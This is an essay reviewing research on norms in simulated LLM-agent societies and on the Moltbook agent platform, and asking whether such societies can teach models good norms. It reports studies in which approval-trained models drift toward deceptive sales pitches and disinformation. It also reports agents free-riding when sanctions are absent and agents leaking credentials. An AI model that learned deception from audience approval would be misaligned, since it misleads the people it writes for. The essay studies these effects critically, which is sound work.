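Punishing people who break a norm is unpleasant, so everyone would rather somebody else did it. In 1986, the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed solving this problem with a metanorm, under which people also punish those who fail to punish. *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies* explains his simulation, in which players differ in boldness, their readiness to break the norm, and in vengefulness, their readiness to punish. The traits of successful players become more common. Axelrod found that punishing only violators was too weak to sustain the norm, but that also punishing those who let violations pass gave players a strong incentive to become vengeful.

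His result assumes that players who punish violators also punish bystanders. If the two tendencies can evolve separately, players become less willing to punish bystanders, and the original problem of how to sustain punishment recurs.

*Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) had seven GPT-4 agents play a version of Axelrod's game. Each agent sat an exam worth about 50 points and could cheat to gain about 30 more. The program announced who had cheated, and in the discussion afterwards any agent could give up 20 points to take 90 from another. The prompts assigned the agents levels of boldness and vengefulness out of seven but didn't mention metanorms.

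Horiguchi and colleagues report that a metanorm emerged by itself, but the behaviour they describe is nearly the reverse of Axelrod's, in which agents punish those who fail to punish cheats. In rounds where almost everyone cheated, agents punished those who had punished cheats, on the grounds that the punishers were disrupting order. This is a second-order norm of a sort, and people in corrupt organisations may recognise it, but it protects violators. A developer who knew only that a metanorm had emerged might train a model to punish whistle-blowers.

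In Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, the metanorm is plainly part of the prompt. Eight agents running on Llama 3 meet in groups of four for meals and split the bill, so ordering the expensive dish amounts to cheating. Each agent's prompt contains one of four strategies. A "Moralist" orders the cheap dish, punishes cheats and punishes anyone who lets cheats off. A "Reluctant Cooperator" cheats until someone punishes it. After each meal, agent A compares itself with a randomly chosen agent B and adopts B's strategy with probability

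p = 1 / (1 + e^−(π_B − π_A))

where π_A and π_B are their payoffs. If B is two points better off, A switches with a probability of 88 per cent.

The Moralists and other punishers took over when the researchers set the loss from being punished at three or six times the loss from punishing. When the researchers let the model decide both losses, the Reluctant Cooperators took over. Neither outcome is much evidence about whether language models hold norms, because the agents did what their prompts said in every case and a formula from evolutionary game theory determined how the strategies spread. The researchers also ran only six simulations, one per condition.

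None of these studies compares its agents' metanorms with people's. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) makes this kind of comparison outside a simulation, using everyday norm violations described on Reddit. It tests whether models can predict how people expect violators and onlookers to feel, and when people think an onlooker should step in.

### Cooperation without a stated norm

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gives agents instructions written to avoid nudging them towards cooperation or greed. In its simulation, GovSim, five agents running on the same model share a resource, such as a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide privately how much to catch, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. From a full lake, the five can together take 50 tons a month indefinitely, but the stock collapses if it falls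 below 5 tons.

The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full 12 months in 8 of 15 runs, but most models never did. Agents that couldn't talk to each other overused the resource by 22 per cent more than agents that could. The conversations were almost entirely about facts and limits. Only about 1 per cent of remarks fell into a category that covers both punishing others and making excuses, so enforcement seems to have been rare.

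Agents in GovSim may show restraint because they can work out the sustainable catch, not because they follow a norm. Someone who owned the whole lake would also leave enough fish to breed. Piatti and colleagues measured how often each model chose a sustainable catch in a separate test without any interaction, and this rate alone accounted for 92 per cent of the differences between models in how long their societies lasted.

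Another experiment is open to the same doubt. Piatti and colleagues wanted agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did, a form of moral reasoning known as universalisation. They added a sentence to each agent's memory warning that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount, and societies lasted four months longer on average. But the sentence also gave agents the most they could take without shrinking the stock, so it might have worked just as well on agents with no interest in morality.

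*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) simulates agents that can punish one another and vote on a community norm. Survival is an even less reliable sign of good norms in this simulation, because societies of agents prompted to be altruistic sometimes harvested so little that they starved.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) ran a variant of the fishing scenario on eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. In this variant, each agent needs seven units of fish a round to stay in the game. With plentiful fish, 72.5 per cent of 40 runs lasted all 12 rounds with at least one survivor, and 52.5 per cent did so without anyone starving. The comparison with GPT-4o's 8 runs in 15 is loose, because the rules differ from GovSim's and fishing was already GovSim's easiest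 scenario, but the problem clearly persists in current models.

Rehm also let the agents write laws as short computer programs, test them and vote on them. The share of runs without starvation rose to 75.0 per cent, though the difference was no longer significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Laws that would expel a particular agent made up about 17 per cent of proposals, but only 1.6 per cent of these passed. In a controlled replay, voters passed a law 8 per cent of the time when a preview named the agent it would remove, and 55 per cent when the removal was due later and the preview named nobody. Expelling an agent to save fish isn't the same as punishing an offender, but a sanction also has to fall on a particular agent, and agents that balk at this will write strict rules and leave them unenforced.

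### Rewards where people would punish

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested directly whether agents pay to enforce cooperation. Seven agents running on the same model played a public-goods game for 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Members of the group with sanctions got 20 extra tokens, and could spend one token to give another member one token or take three away. The prompts explained the rules and the history but suggested no goal or norm. The researchers took their human figures from an earlier experiment that offered people the same choice.

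| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

Llama-3.3-70B matches people almost perfectly in contributions and choice of group, but it hands out about 17 rewards for every punishment, whereas people punished more often than they rewarded. Each token an agent spends on a reward gives the recipient one token, so agents that reward one another lose nothing overall. Training data drawn from these transcripts would contain many examples of agents rewarding one another and very few of what people do about free-riders.

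The paper's title refers to the reasoning models, which cooperated less. o1-mini contributed five tokens or fewer in 69 per cent of its choices, and in one of them it explained that giving nothing would maximise its own payoff where nobody could impose sanctions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't by itself lead to cooperation. That conclusion is fair, but it doesn't mean that every reasoning model will free-ride, since the models are old and two of the five reasoning set-ups had a single run each. In Huynh and colleagues' game about a shared danger, most of the newer models contributed too readily, even when giving could only lose them money.

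### Telling a norm from a regularity

Agents in a society may all do the same thing without following a norm, as commuters do when they open their umbrellas in the rain. To find out whether a norm is responsible, researchers can change the conditions that a norm depends on. Carlos, for example, may have stopped smoking in the café for any of four reasons.

| Why Carlos doesn't smoke indoors | The others still don't smoke, but say they wouldn't mind | The others mind, but can no longer rebuke or penalise him | A newcomer lights up |
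|---|---|---|---|
| He follows a social norm | He starts again | He mostly refrains | He objects, or supports someone who does |
| His prompt forbids it | He refrains | He refrains | He says nothing, unless the prompt covers this |
| He avoids rebukes | He starts again | He starts again | He says nothing |
| He copies the others | He refrains | He refrains | He may light up too |

The test in the first column follows Bicchieri's definition most closely, because it changes what Carlos expects others to think while keeping their behavior the same. It can't distinguish a norm from a wish to avoid trouble, so researchers also need the second test. When o1-mini explained why it contributed nothing, it pointed to the absence of sanctions, which suggests that it would fail the second test. The third column tests enforcement. An agent could pass the first two tests and still never correct a newcomer,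 and its norm would then probably not last.

Two of the studies included newcomers. Piatti and colleagues added a selfish agent to groups of four GPT-4o agents after the groups had had three months to settle down. The resource lasted the full year in 5 of 15 runs, compared with 8 without the newcomer, a difference that could easily be chance. In one run the group persuaded the newcomer to take smaller catches, as people with a norm would try to do.

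Li and colleagues tested how a newcomer learns rules, with more encouraging results. They took eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had learned perfectly and also gave all the other agents a pointless habit, such as always using the same exit. Ignoring the habit carried no penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol still succeeded every time on six of the rules. The habit interfered with the other two, but the model never mistook it for the rule. At least one current model can therefore distinguish what a community does from what it enforces, even if it learns slowly from watching.

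A longer experiment could combine these ideas. Researchers would plant a silly rule in a few agents' prompts, such as that customers must leave the café by the left door. They would let the society settle, then replace its members one at a time with newcomers whose prompts don't mention the rule. Once all the original agents are gone, the rule can survive only if newcomers have learned it from others and taught it in turn. If customers still leave by the left door and correct those who don't, the society can sustain a norm that didn't come from its language model. If they have gone back to using the nearest door, training on that society would mostly teach a model the norms that the agents' model already had.

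## Observation of live agent platforms: what Moltbook shows

In the societies described so far, researchers chose the agents' task and wrote most of their instructions. No researcher scripted the agents' behaviour on Moltbook, a website that opened in late January 2026. It works like Reddit, except that its members are AI agents. They write posts in topic-based communities called submolts, comment on one another's posts, and vote them up or down. People are officially only "welcome to observe".

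The agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software for personal assistants. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) notes that they also do other work, such as writing code for their owners. An owner describes the agent's character in a file called SOUL.md, and Moltbook supplies a file called SKILL.md, which suggests topics and sets how often the agent visits. At intervals of at least four hours, the software activates the agent and shows it some posts, and the model may then write something itself.

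Moltbook grew very fast and then shrank. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) reports about 124,000 weekly active agents at the peak and less than a tenth of that by October. Meta agreed to buy the site in March, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). A Meta executive quoted in The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents* praised Moltbook's registry, which ties agents to human owners. In early October the site still had about 10,000 new posts a day, but only a few dozen new agents.

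### Less conversation than on Reddit

For *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) collected 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from Moltbook's first 12 days and fine-tuned a model on them. A few agents wrote most of the posts, as a few people do on human sites. Most of the 34,905 agents that posted did so fewer than ten times, while the busiest posted about 5,000 times.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found that comments were concentrated too, with four accounts writing 32 per cent of those in an early sample. Nearly all of these were posted on 5 February, often within seconds of one another, and one person with a script could have produced them. Brach and colleagues' data include that day, and their filters removed almost nothing, so their comment figures may partly reflect the output of a few scripts.

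The table compares Moltbook with human sites. The figure for direct replies comes from *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026), which covers nine days of activity.

| Measure | Moltbook | People | Study of Moltbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments that reply directly to the post | 89% | About 60% on Reddit | Zhang and colleagues |
| Upvotes when a post has ten times as many comments | About 6 times as many | About 10 times as many on Reddit | De Marzo and colleagues |
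| Links between members that go both ways | 1.1% | 20–30% in human social networks | Li |

Zhang and colleagues found a higher share of two-way links, 4.1 per cent, but still describe an "illusion of sociality" in which agents talk about community without keeping up conversations. The comparison with people is rough, because human social networks include sites where friends follow one another. On a forum like Reddit, where people mostly answer strangers, fewer links may go both ways.

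The median post in the Moltbook Files got its first comment after 34 seconds. Comments could arrive this quickly even if the agents weren't eager to respond. If each of the 16,419 agents that commented had woken at a random moment once every four hours, more than one would have woken every second on average, so an agent would have arrived soon after any new post.

Brach and colleagues' software classed two thirds of Moltbook posts as neutral and found anger to be the main emotion in only 63, or 0.03 per cent. They suspect this is because models are trained to avoid hostile language. They didn't run the software on Reddit, but *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge text from both sites. Attacks on other members were about equally common in agents' and people's posts, but much rarer in agents' comments than in people's. Comments are also where people normally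 tell off rule-breakers, so agents' comments may be less hostile partly because agents enforce norms less often.

De Marzo and colleagues emphasise the similarities between agents and people. On Moltbook, as on human sites, a few posts attract enormous discussions while most attract little, and interest in a post fades about as fast as it does on Twitter. These are weak patterns, in the sense used in pattern-oriented modelling, because many mechanisms can produce them. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) studied thousands of agents that had started using a small public wiki to help one another pass a timed test. Each page was internally consistent but differed from the others, which an observer might have taken for local custom. A simple model reproduced this pattern by having agents copy whatever they happened to see,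 without any expectations about what others approve of.

### Churches, governments and house styles

Zhang and colleagues report that the agents developed governance, economies and organised religion within three to five days. Their evidence for governance is a keyword search that found 99,952 mentions. A post calling for a constitution would count towards that total even if no agent obeyed one. The religion, Crustafarianism, had five tenets and a lobster god, but its community had only 51 subscribers and 153 posts. Half of the submolts (Moltbook's communities) that received any posts were active for less than two hours. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the agents shared beliefs or reproduced patterns from their training data.

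Feng and colleagues looked for norms by grouping similar posts within each submolt and asking a language model whether each group showed a clear norm. The model identified at least one norm in 130 of 189 submolts. This method detects regularities, some of which have nothing to do with approval. For example, many of the posts were commands in a token-trading scheme called mbc-20. These commands all had the same format because software had to read them, so agents had a reason to use it whether or not other agents approved.

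Another apparent custom was to write about "my human", a phrase that appeared in 17 per cent of early posts. Li traced it to a suggestion in SKILL.md that agents share something they had helped their human with that day.

### Sanctions and their effects

Moltbook has a built-in sanction, the downvote, but agents hardly use it. De Marzo and colleagues found that only 1.3 per cent of posts with comments had any downvotes. Upvotes are a doubtful sign of approval, because one popular post explained, with working code, how to exploit a flaw in the voting system.

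Agents did complain in words. On 9 February, mbc-20 commands made up 96 per cent of all new posts, and some appeared in communities devoted to other subjects. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the scheme in such communities, of which 305 were complaints. One objected that every other post was spam and there were "zero actual conversations". Complaints also appeared in half of the communities that discussed the scheme but had received none of its posts, so some bystanders complained too. But the month's data contain about 2,000 mbc-20 posts for every complaint, and a complaint addressed to readers in general may never reach the agent that posted the commands.

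There is also some evidence that agents' replies depend on a post's content. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, found that posts telling agents to do something were more likely than other posts to draw norm-enforcing replies, such as warnings about unsafe behaviour. They left open whether such replies changed anyone's later behaviour.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether feedback in general changes what agents write. They took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked out the best- and worst-scoring 30 per cent, and checked whether its next ten posts became more like the best and less like the worst. The shift was no larger than it would have been with random scores. Commenting on a post also did not make an agent's later posts more like it.

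This doesn't show that agents ignore punishment, because so few of them received any. Low-scoring posts had usually just received few upvotes. The test also compares the overall content and wording of many posts, so it could miss a specific change. If an agent like Carlos, the smoker in the simulated café, gave up one bad habit and otherwise wrote as before, the average content and wording of his posts would barely change.

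Feng and colleagues seem to contradict this result. They compared agents' posts with the descriptions on their profiles, and found that 71 per cent of 9,214 agents strayed further from their descriptions after their most upvoted post. They conclude that rewards pull agents away from their personas. But they didn't check whether agents strayed as much after an ordinary post, and the drift could have other causes. Agents' posts were already becoming less like their profiles during their first week, and any agent that joined the token trade after its best post would also seem to have strayed from its description.

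Agents' posts and comments matched their profiles poorly to begin with. Feng and colleagues set a threshold that 5 per cent of randomly paired posts and profiles would pass, and only 5.8 per cent of agents' posts and 11 per cent of their comments passed it. They say that people stick more closely to their declared interests, but give no Reddit figure. A public profile may differ from the SOUL.md file that goes into the prompt, so the agents may have followed their instructions more closely than they matched their profiles.

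### How much people steered the agents

When Moltbook had 1.5 million registered agents, the security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled them, an average of 88 each. Wiz also found that the site's database was open to anyone, and the news site 404 Media reported that people could use it to post as any agent. The broadcaster DW reported that critics thought people had written many of the posts.

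Activity peaked during American and European working hours. Zhang and colleagues take this as indirect evidence that people were prompting most of the agents directly. However, OpenClaw can run on an owner's computer, so some agents may have stopped when their owners closed their laptops at night.

Li tried to separate autonomous agents from human-influenced ones by how regularly they posted. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, unlike one that a person prompts. For each of 9,838 agents, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Li classed agents with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous (15 per cent), those above 1 as human-influenced (55 per cent) and the rest as unclear. Li then looked for the first posts on six themes that had made headlines, including consciousness, hostility to humans and Crustafarianism, and found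 that none came from a clearly autonomous agent.

The finding about the headlines is more convincing than the percentages. An agent that woke exactly every four hours but posted at random only one time in ten would score about 0.95, close to the human-influenced range, even without human intervention. Li did not know for certain how any of the agents were operated, and relied for validation on a 44-hour shutdown after which all agents had to log in again. Irregular posters made up 88 per cent of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the shutdown. That fits with people returning to prompt their agents, but regular agents also needed a person to log them back in. Crustafarianism's share of posts fell by almost two thirds after the shutdown, which might mean that people had been promoting it or that interest in the joke had faded.

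De Marzo and colleagues argue that there was too much activity for people to have directed each interaction. They are probably right, but an owner can shape an agent's behaviour without being present. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes configuration files that set an agent's beliefs, tone and rules for posting. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) prints the rules for one agent, SENTINEL, which tell it to avoid controversial positions and ignore posts that seem provocative. Someone who saw SENTINEL stay out of a quarrel might mistake the effect of these rules for a community norm of restraint. To distinguish the two, researchers would need the agents' private instructions as well as their public posts.

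### Failures without causes

Moltbook is most useful for revealing problems that the designers of a simulated society might not think to test for. Its agents published passwords and access keys, and about half of the comments in an early dataset were exact copies of others. A token scheme took over almost the whole site for a day. A developer could introduce a similar flood of spam into a simulated town and see whether its agents object, join in or ignore it.

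Agents' behavior is much harder to explain on Moltbook than in NormGym, where Li and colleagues could tell whether an agent had learned a rule because they had chosen the rule and controlled the penalties. Nobody has a list of the rules on Moltbook, and researchers don't know the models and prompts behind most of its agents. In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) allows that the thin interaction may be a hollow imitation of human social media or a social life that looks very different from ours, and a record of posts is consistent with both.

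Moltbook's agents also don't represent any group of people whose norms a developer might want to teach. Their owners chose to install OpenClaw, and many gave their agents characters unlike their own. Even if the agents behaved much like Reddit users, this would be weak evidence about norms, because language models are trained on a great deal of Reddit text and Moltbook looks like Reddit.

An experiment on Moltbook could show whether rebukes make agents less likely to post spam again. Researchers could find several hundred agents that had posted the same kind of spam, reply to a random half of them with an objection, and count how many in each half posted it again. To find out whether agents respond as people do, the researchers would also have to send the same objections to people who post spam on Reddit.

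## Whether an accurate society would be a good teacher

Suppose a simulated society passed every test described so far. Its agents would answer surveys as people do, and they would punish free-riders and give up a bad habit after a rebuke about as often as people do. A developer who wanted to train a model on this society would still have to explain why the model should behave as people do.

### From "is" to "ought"

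An accurate simulation of an office might include managers who avoid hiring applicants with foreign names because they expect colleagues to disapprove, salespeople who pad their expenses and resent anyone who doesn't, and staff who stay until the boss leaves even though each of them privately thinks it's pointless. Discrimination, dishonesty and conformity can all be social norms in Bicchieri's sense. An accurate simulation has to include such norms where they exist, so a model trained on it might learn them.

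David Hume remarked in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. Philosophers usually take this to show that no moral conclusion follows from facts alone. In the office, the facts are that salespeople pad their expenses, that they punish those who don't, and that the simulation reproduces both. To conclude that a model should approve of padding, one has to add the premise that a model should approve of whatever the people it learned from approve of, which hardly anyone would accept once it was stated openly.

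*The Specification Trap* (2025) applies Hume's point to the usual ways of training models. When people mark the better of two replies, they record what they chose. More such records can't settle whether they chose rightly, so training on human ratings has the same problem.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) considers letting many agents interact in a simulated social world and keeping those that seem most moral, but developers would first have to decide what counts as most moral. Gabriel also lists reasons not to treat people's behaviour as a guide: people make choices that harm themselves, some want to harm others or control their lives, and those who have had few opportunities may have learned to ask for little. A faithful simulation of a poor district could therefore teach a model that people there need less help than others.

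Some philosophers think that facts can imply obligations. John Searle argued that if Jones has promised to pay Smith five dollars, it follows that Jones ought to pay, because promising creates an obligation. "That's the rule here" seems to imply an obligation in the same way. But Searle's argument shows what an institution requires of its members, and leaves open whether anyone should comply. A slave society has rules too, and Valentini (2024), in *Do Socially Constructed Norms have Moral Force?*, points out that public acceptance doesn't make them morally valid.

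### Norms with some authority of their own

Most norms are nothing like slavery, and some seem to deserve respect simply because people hold them. This is clearest when a norm helps people coordinate. It hardly matters whether a queue forms to the left or the right of a door, but once it forms to the left, a second queue on the right only causes confusion. An accurate prediction of what people do there is nearly all a model needs. The exception is coordination that harms someone else, as when the salespeople all pad their claims and their employer pays for it.

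Valentini argues more generally that familiar principles, such as not endangering others or not free-riding, explain why people should follow many norms, but not why the norm's existence should matter. Suppose someone borrows a camper's cooking pot without asking, washes it and puts it back before the owner returns. The borrower has done no damage but still seems to have wronged the owner. If property is a matter of convention, the convention itself must matter morally.

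Valentini's explanation is that we owe some respect to other people's commitments, and that a norm consists partly of such commitments. Valentini, an Italian living in Britain, felt bound to queue at bus stops because the locals wanted people to. The obligation holds only if the commitments are authentic, morally permissible and not too burdensome to respect, and even then other considerations can outweigh it.

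The British queue passes these tests, but the three office norms don't. Avoiding foreign applicants and padding expenses fail because they are impermissible, and staying late fails because nobody believes in the rule. Bicchieri would still call staying late a norm, since people expect others to disapprove if they leave, but Valentini regards a norm that rests on such a mistaken expectation as a kind of illusion. Researchers can therefore detect a norm from an agent's prediction of what others think, but to decide whether a model should learn it, they also need to know those others' private opinions, which the agent may have predicted wrongly.

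Even with perfect answers to both questions, the developer would still have to apply the test of permissibility, which takes a moral judgement that no record of the office contains. Other philosophers doubt the argument itself. Nieswandt (2024), in *Must I Honor Your Convictions?*, questions whether there is a duty to honour other people's convictions, and whether Valentini's conditions are informative enough to be useful. Klosko (2024), in *Political Obligations and Respect for Social Norms*, objects that the view yields only very weak reasons to obey the law. Weak reasons may be enough for a chatbot to choose between using a first name and a surname, but not to decide whether to help conceal a fraud.

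If norms get their authority from people's commitments, a simulated society can't create binding norms. Its agents might invent a rule about which door to use, but a model that ignored the rule would wrong nobody. Simulated deliberation has the same limit. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) proposes that the principles for AI systems should come from a fair process of social deliberation, and that people should actively endorse them. A vote by a thousand simulated agents would have no authority over people who were never asked. At best, it would be a forecast of what people might endorse, which could help in drafting proposals to put to them.

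### An audience that rewards deception

El and Zou's experiment shows how a simulation can predict people's choices and still teach a model badly. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social-media posts about news articles, and told the models to stay truthful.

For each item, a model wrote two messages. An audience of twenty GPT-4o-mini agents, each with its own persona, read both, commented on them and picked one. In one version of the training, the model learned to imitate the message that most of the audience had picked. In the other, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked new messages for deception and other harms.

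The table gives the results for the version that also learned from comments. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the same model before training, minus 50 percentage points.

| Task | Gain in points (Qwen, Llama) | Harm | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0.5, 5.9 | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9%, 1.3% | 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Elections | 3.0, 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.7%, 7.2% | 5.1%, 6.4% |
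| Elections | (as above) | Populist rhetoric | 26.7%, 29.9% | 23.0%, 25.0% |
| Social media | 7.5, 2.4 | Disinformation | 1.7%, 4.8% | 7.8%, 5.5% |
| Social media | (as above) | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6%, 1.9% | 1.0%, 1.4% |

Harm rose in nine of the ten cases, all except Llama's disinformation on social media. Many of the increases are small. Llama's misrepresentations, for example, rose from about 23 to 27 in 1,024 sales pitches. El and Zou pair a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing in their summary, but those figures come from different versions of the training.

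The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou gave the agents demographic profiles instead of biographies, populist rhetoric again rose by an average of 19 per cent of its starting level, and misrepresentation by 18 per cent. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. A comparison with a model trained on randomly picked messages would also help, since some of the drift may come from fine-tuning a model on its own writing, however the examples are picked.

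In one sales pitch, the trained Llama or Qwen model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. The audience saw only the pitches, so it couldn't object. It was also asked which pitch it preferred, and a person can prefer a pitch without thinking it acceptable to make up a material. To measure the norm, researchers would have to show the agents the product description as well and ask how appropriate most people would find the claim. Agents that had picked the silicone pitch might well condemn it, and a model trained on those ratings would then learn not to invent materials. The experiment is therefore evidence about training on approval, but it is little evidence of whether the audience's norms permit deception.

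The simulation predicted people's choices well. El and Zou showed people pairs of pitches, one written by Llama before training and one after, and people picked the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent. The simulated audience had favoured the trained model by almost the same margin. A developer who validated the simulated audience by this test alone would have accepted it as a teacher.

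### Agents that are nicer than people

Simulated societies often have the opposite fault. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (Bian, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared chatroom conversations between agents with two collections of human chats, using eight models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Each agent had a social role, and the agents took turns to speak. They were more positive than people, repeated one another more, stayed longer on whatever topic came up first, and used fewer words that express disagreement.

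The models also gave their societies an unrealistic mix of occupations. Between 27 and 62 per cent of the roles they generated were professionals, such as engineers and teachers, compared with about 10 per cent of the world's workers. Farm workers, labourers and others in elementary occupations make up 40 per cent of the world's workers but at most 6 per cent of the generated roles. This skew probably comes from the models' training data. Bian and colleagues counted mentions of occupations in Google's collection of digitised books and found that 52 per cent referred to professionals and less than 2 per cent to the farm and elementary group.

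Bian and colleagues also varied the size of the chatroom from 2 to 32 agents, using one small Llama model. In groups of more than about five, the tone became steadily more positive and the agents' remarks more alike. They warn that large simulations may under-represent minority views. That is plausible, but they measured the similarity of remarks and didn't count opinions.

The human chats were between pairs of paid crowdworkers, many of whom were playing an assigned character and getting to know a stranger. These chats are a poor match for a group discussion. But strangers making small talk are probably politer than passengers dealing with a queue-jumper, so agents might differ even more from people at a bus stop than from the crowdworkers.

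Bian and colleagues suspect that the models learned to be agreeable from human feedback. People rated the replies in one dataset and GPT-4 rated those in another, and in both the preferred replies were more positive in tone than the rejected ones. The researchers acknowledge that this is only a correlation. Two models trained to reason were closer to people, and the tone of one, OpenAI's o3, did not differ measurably from that of one of the two sets of human chats.

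### The fidelity dilemma

A developer can't easily correct this by using agents without approval training. Base models predict people's moves better than approval-trained models do once a game has gone on for a while. Shapira and colleagues conclude that developers face a trade-off between making models useful to people and making them good stand-ins for people.

In a society of approval-trained agents, the passengers at the bus stop forgive the man who jumps the queue, so a model trained on the transcripts gets too few examples of how people handle conflict. In a society of base-model agents, one passenger may swear at him, and another may hold a grudge and jump the queue the next day. The second society could be a much better simulation, but few developers would want a chatbot that talks like those passengers.

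The dilemma is hardest to avoid when a model imitates the agents. A model that learns from ratings can also learn from bad behaviour, because a low rating can push it away from that behaviour, as in Stable Alignment. The base models could then act out the scene while a separate rater scores it. But if the raters are approval-trained agents, the same bias towards a pleasant tone may lead them to rate the woman's objection low and the intruder's apology high.

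### People as the judges

Alternatively, the society could supply the situations and their consequences while people supply the judgements. Base-model agents might act out a scene in which a man pushes into a queue, a woman objects, and someone at the back misses the last bus home. People would rate what each character did, and the developer would train on their ratings. Huffman and colleagues paid 34 cents a judgement. At that rate, five judgements on each of 10,000 scenes would cost $17,000.

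This arrangement uses the simulation only for what a simulation can get right, which is predicting how people will react. If a woman objects to a queue-jumper, the simulation predicts whether she will get an apology or an insult, and researchers can check that prediction against what happens to people. The judges decide whether she was right to object.

Human judges can rate only what they see, however. If simulated customers never find out that the watch case isn't silicone, or readily forgive the seller, the lie will look harmless. Overly agreeable agents can therefore distort the training signal even when every rating comes from a person. The judges also can't rate situations that never come up, and a model that rarely generates farm labourers will produce few disputes over a day's wages. A developer would need to take some situations from real sources, such as complaints to employers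 or letters to advice columns, and simulate what happens next.

The judges' ratings are facts about people, so Hume's problem remains. If the judges came from the office described earlier, they might see nothing wrong with rejecting applicants who have foreign names. But the developer now has to defend the premise that "a model should follow the judgement of people who know the consequences, and who include those affected". This is still a moral claim, but far more people could accept it than "a model should do what people do", which is false in many cases. The developer can also ask the judges for reasons, let them hear from the rejected applicants, and let them change their minds.

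### Whose norms count

Judges who know all the consequences may still disagree because they belong to groups with different norms. Suppose 100 people rate, from 0 to 9, how appropriate it is for a woman to shake a male colleague's hand and how appropriate it is for her to decline politely. Eighty of them rate shaking hands 8 and declining 2. The other 20, whose religion discourages such contact, rate shaking hands 2 and declining 8.

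The average is 6.8 for shaking hands and 3.2 for declining. A model trained on these averages learns that declining is wrong, only somewhat less firmly than if the minority of 20 didn't exist. When a woman from the minority asks it how to decline, it may advise her to shake hands. El and Zou's method would leave even less of the minority's view, because it keeps only the message that most of the audience picked. The model imitates the same message whether the vote is 11 to 9 or 20 to 0.

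The mathematical model in *Alignment by Socialization* seems at first to offer the minority some protection. In each round, many copies of an agent choose between two actions, and only those that take the rewarded action are copied again. The rewarded action is the same for every copy. Suppose it is A in 80 per cent of rounds and B in the other 20 per cent. A population that always takes A dies out the first time B is rewarded. In the population that grows fastest, 80 per cent of copies take A and 20 per cent take B, although each copy is then rewarded only 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

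The protection disappears when each copy is judged by its own user, as chatbots usually are. Some copies then succeed in every round, and the population grows fastest if all of them side with the majority. An 80–20 split would do little for the minority anyway, because a chatbot that recommended declining to a random fifth of its users would mostly give that advice to women it didn't suit.

The mathematical model also lets the rewarded action depend on the situation, which is more helpful here. If the situation includes the user's religion, the agent can learn a different answer for each religious group. But the agent learns whatever its environment rewards, and *Alignment by Socialization* stresses that the rewarded behaviour may not be what people ought to value and may not reflect everyone's preferences equally. The paper's evidence comes from theory and small neural networks. It recommends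 that the people whose judgements an agent is meant to follow should keep deciding what is rewarded after the agent is in use.

Learning each group's norms separately requires knowing them, and simulated respondents tend to vary less than the people they represent. Members of a group may also disagree. If older men in the religious minority insist on the rule and many younger women reject it, a simulation that gives the group a single norm presents the men's view as the whole group's. Gabriel argues that designers may have to build in limits when a practice is oppressive, even if most of a society supports the practice.

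Groups that share a space also cannot all follow their own norms. At the bus stop, a chatbot that helps one passenger get on sooner makes another wait. In a later talk, *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel argued that telling an AI system to be helpful, honest and harmless gives too little guidance when it deals with several parties. The Stable Alignment rating prompt includes those three among its four criteria, and none of the three determines whose wait matters more.

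In the 2020 paper, Gabriel suggests looking for a fair way to choose principles instead of trying to establish which morality is true. One approach is to find principles that people already share, perhaps for different reasons. Both groups in the handshake example might agree that nobody should have to touch a colleague, one because of its religion and the other because it values personal freedom. Another, from the philosopher John Rawls, is to ask what people would choose if they didn't know which group they belonged to. Someone who might be among the 20 would probably want a rule that lets people decline.

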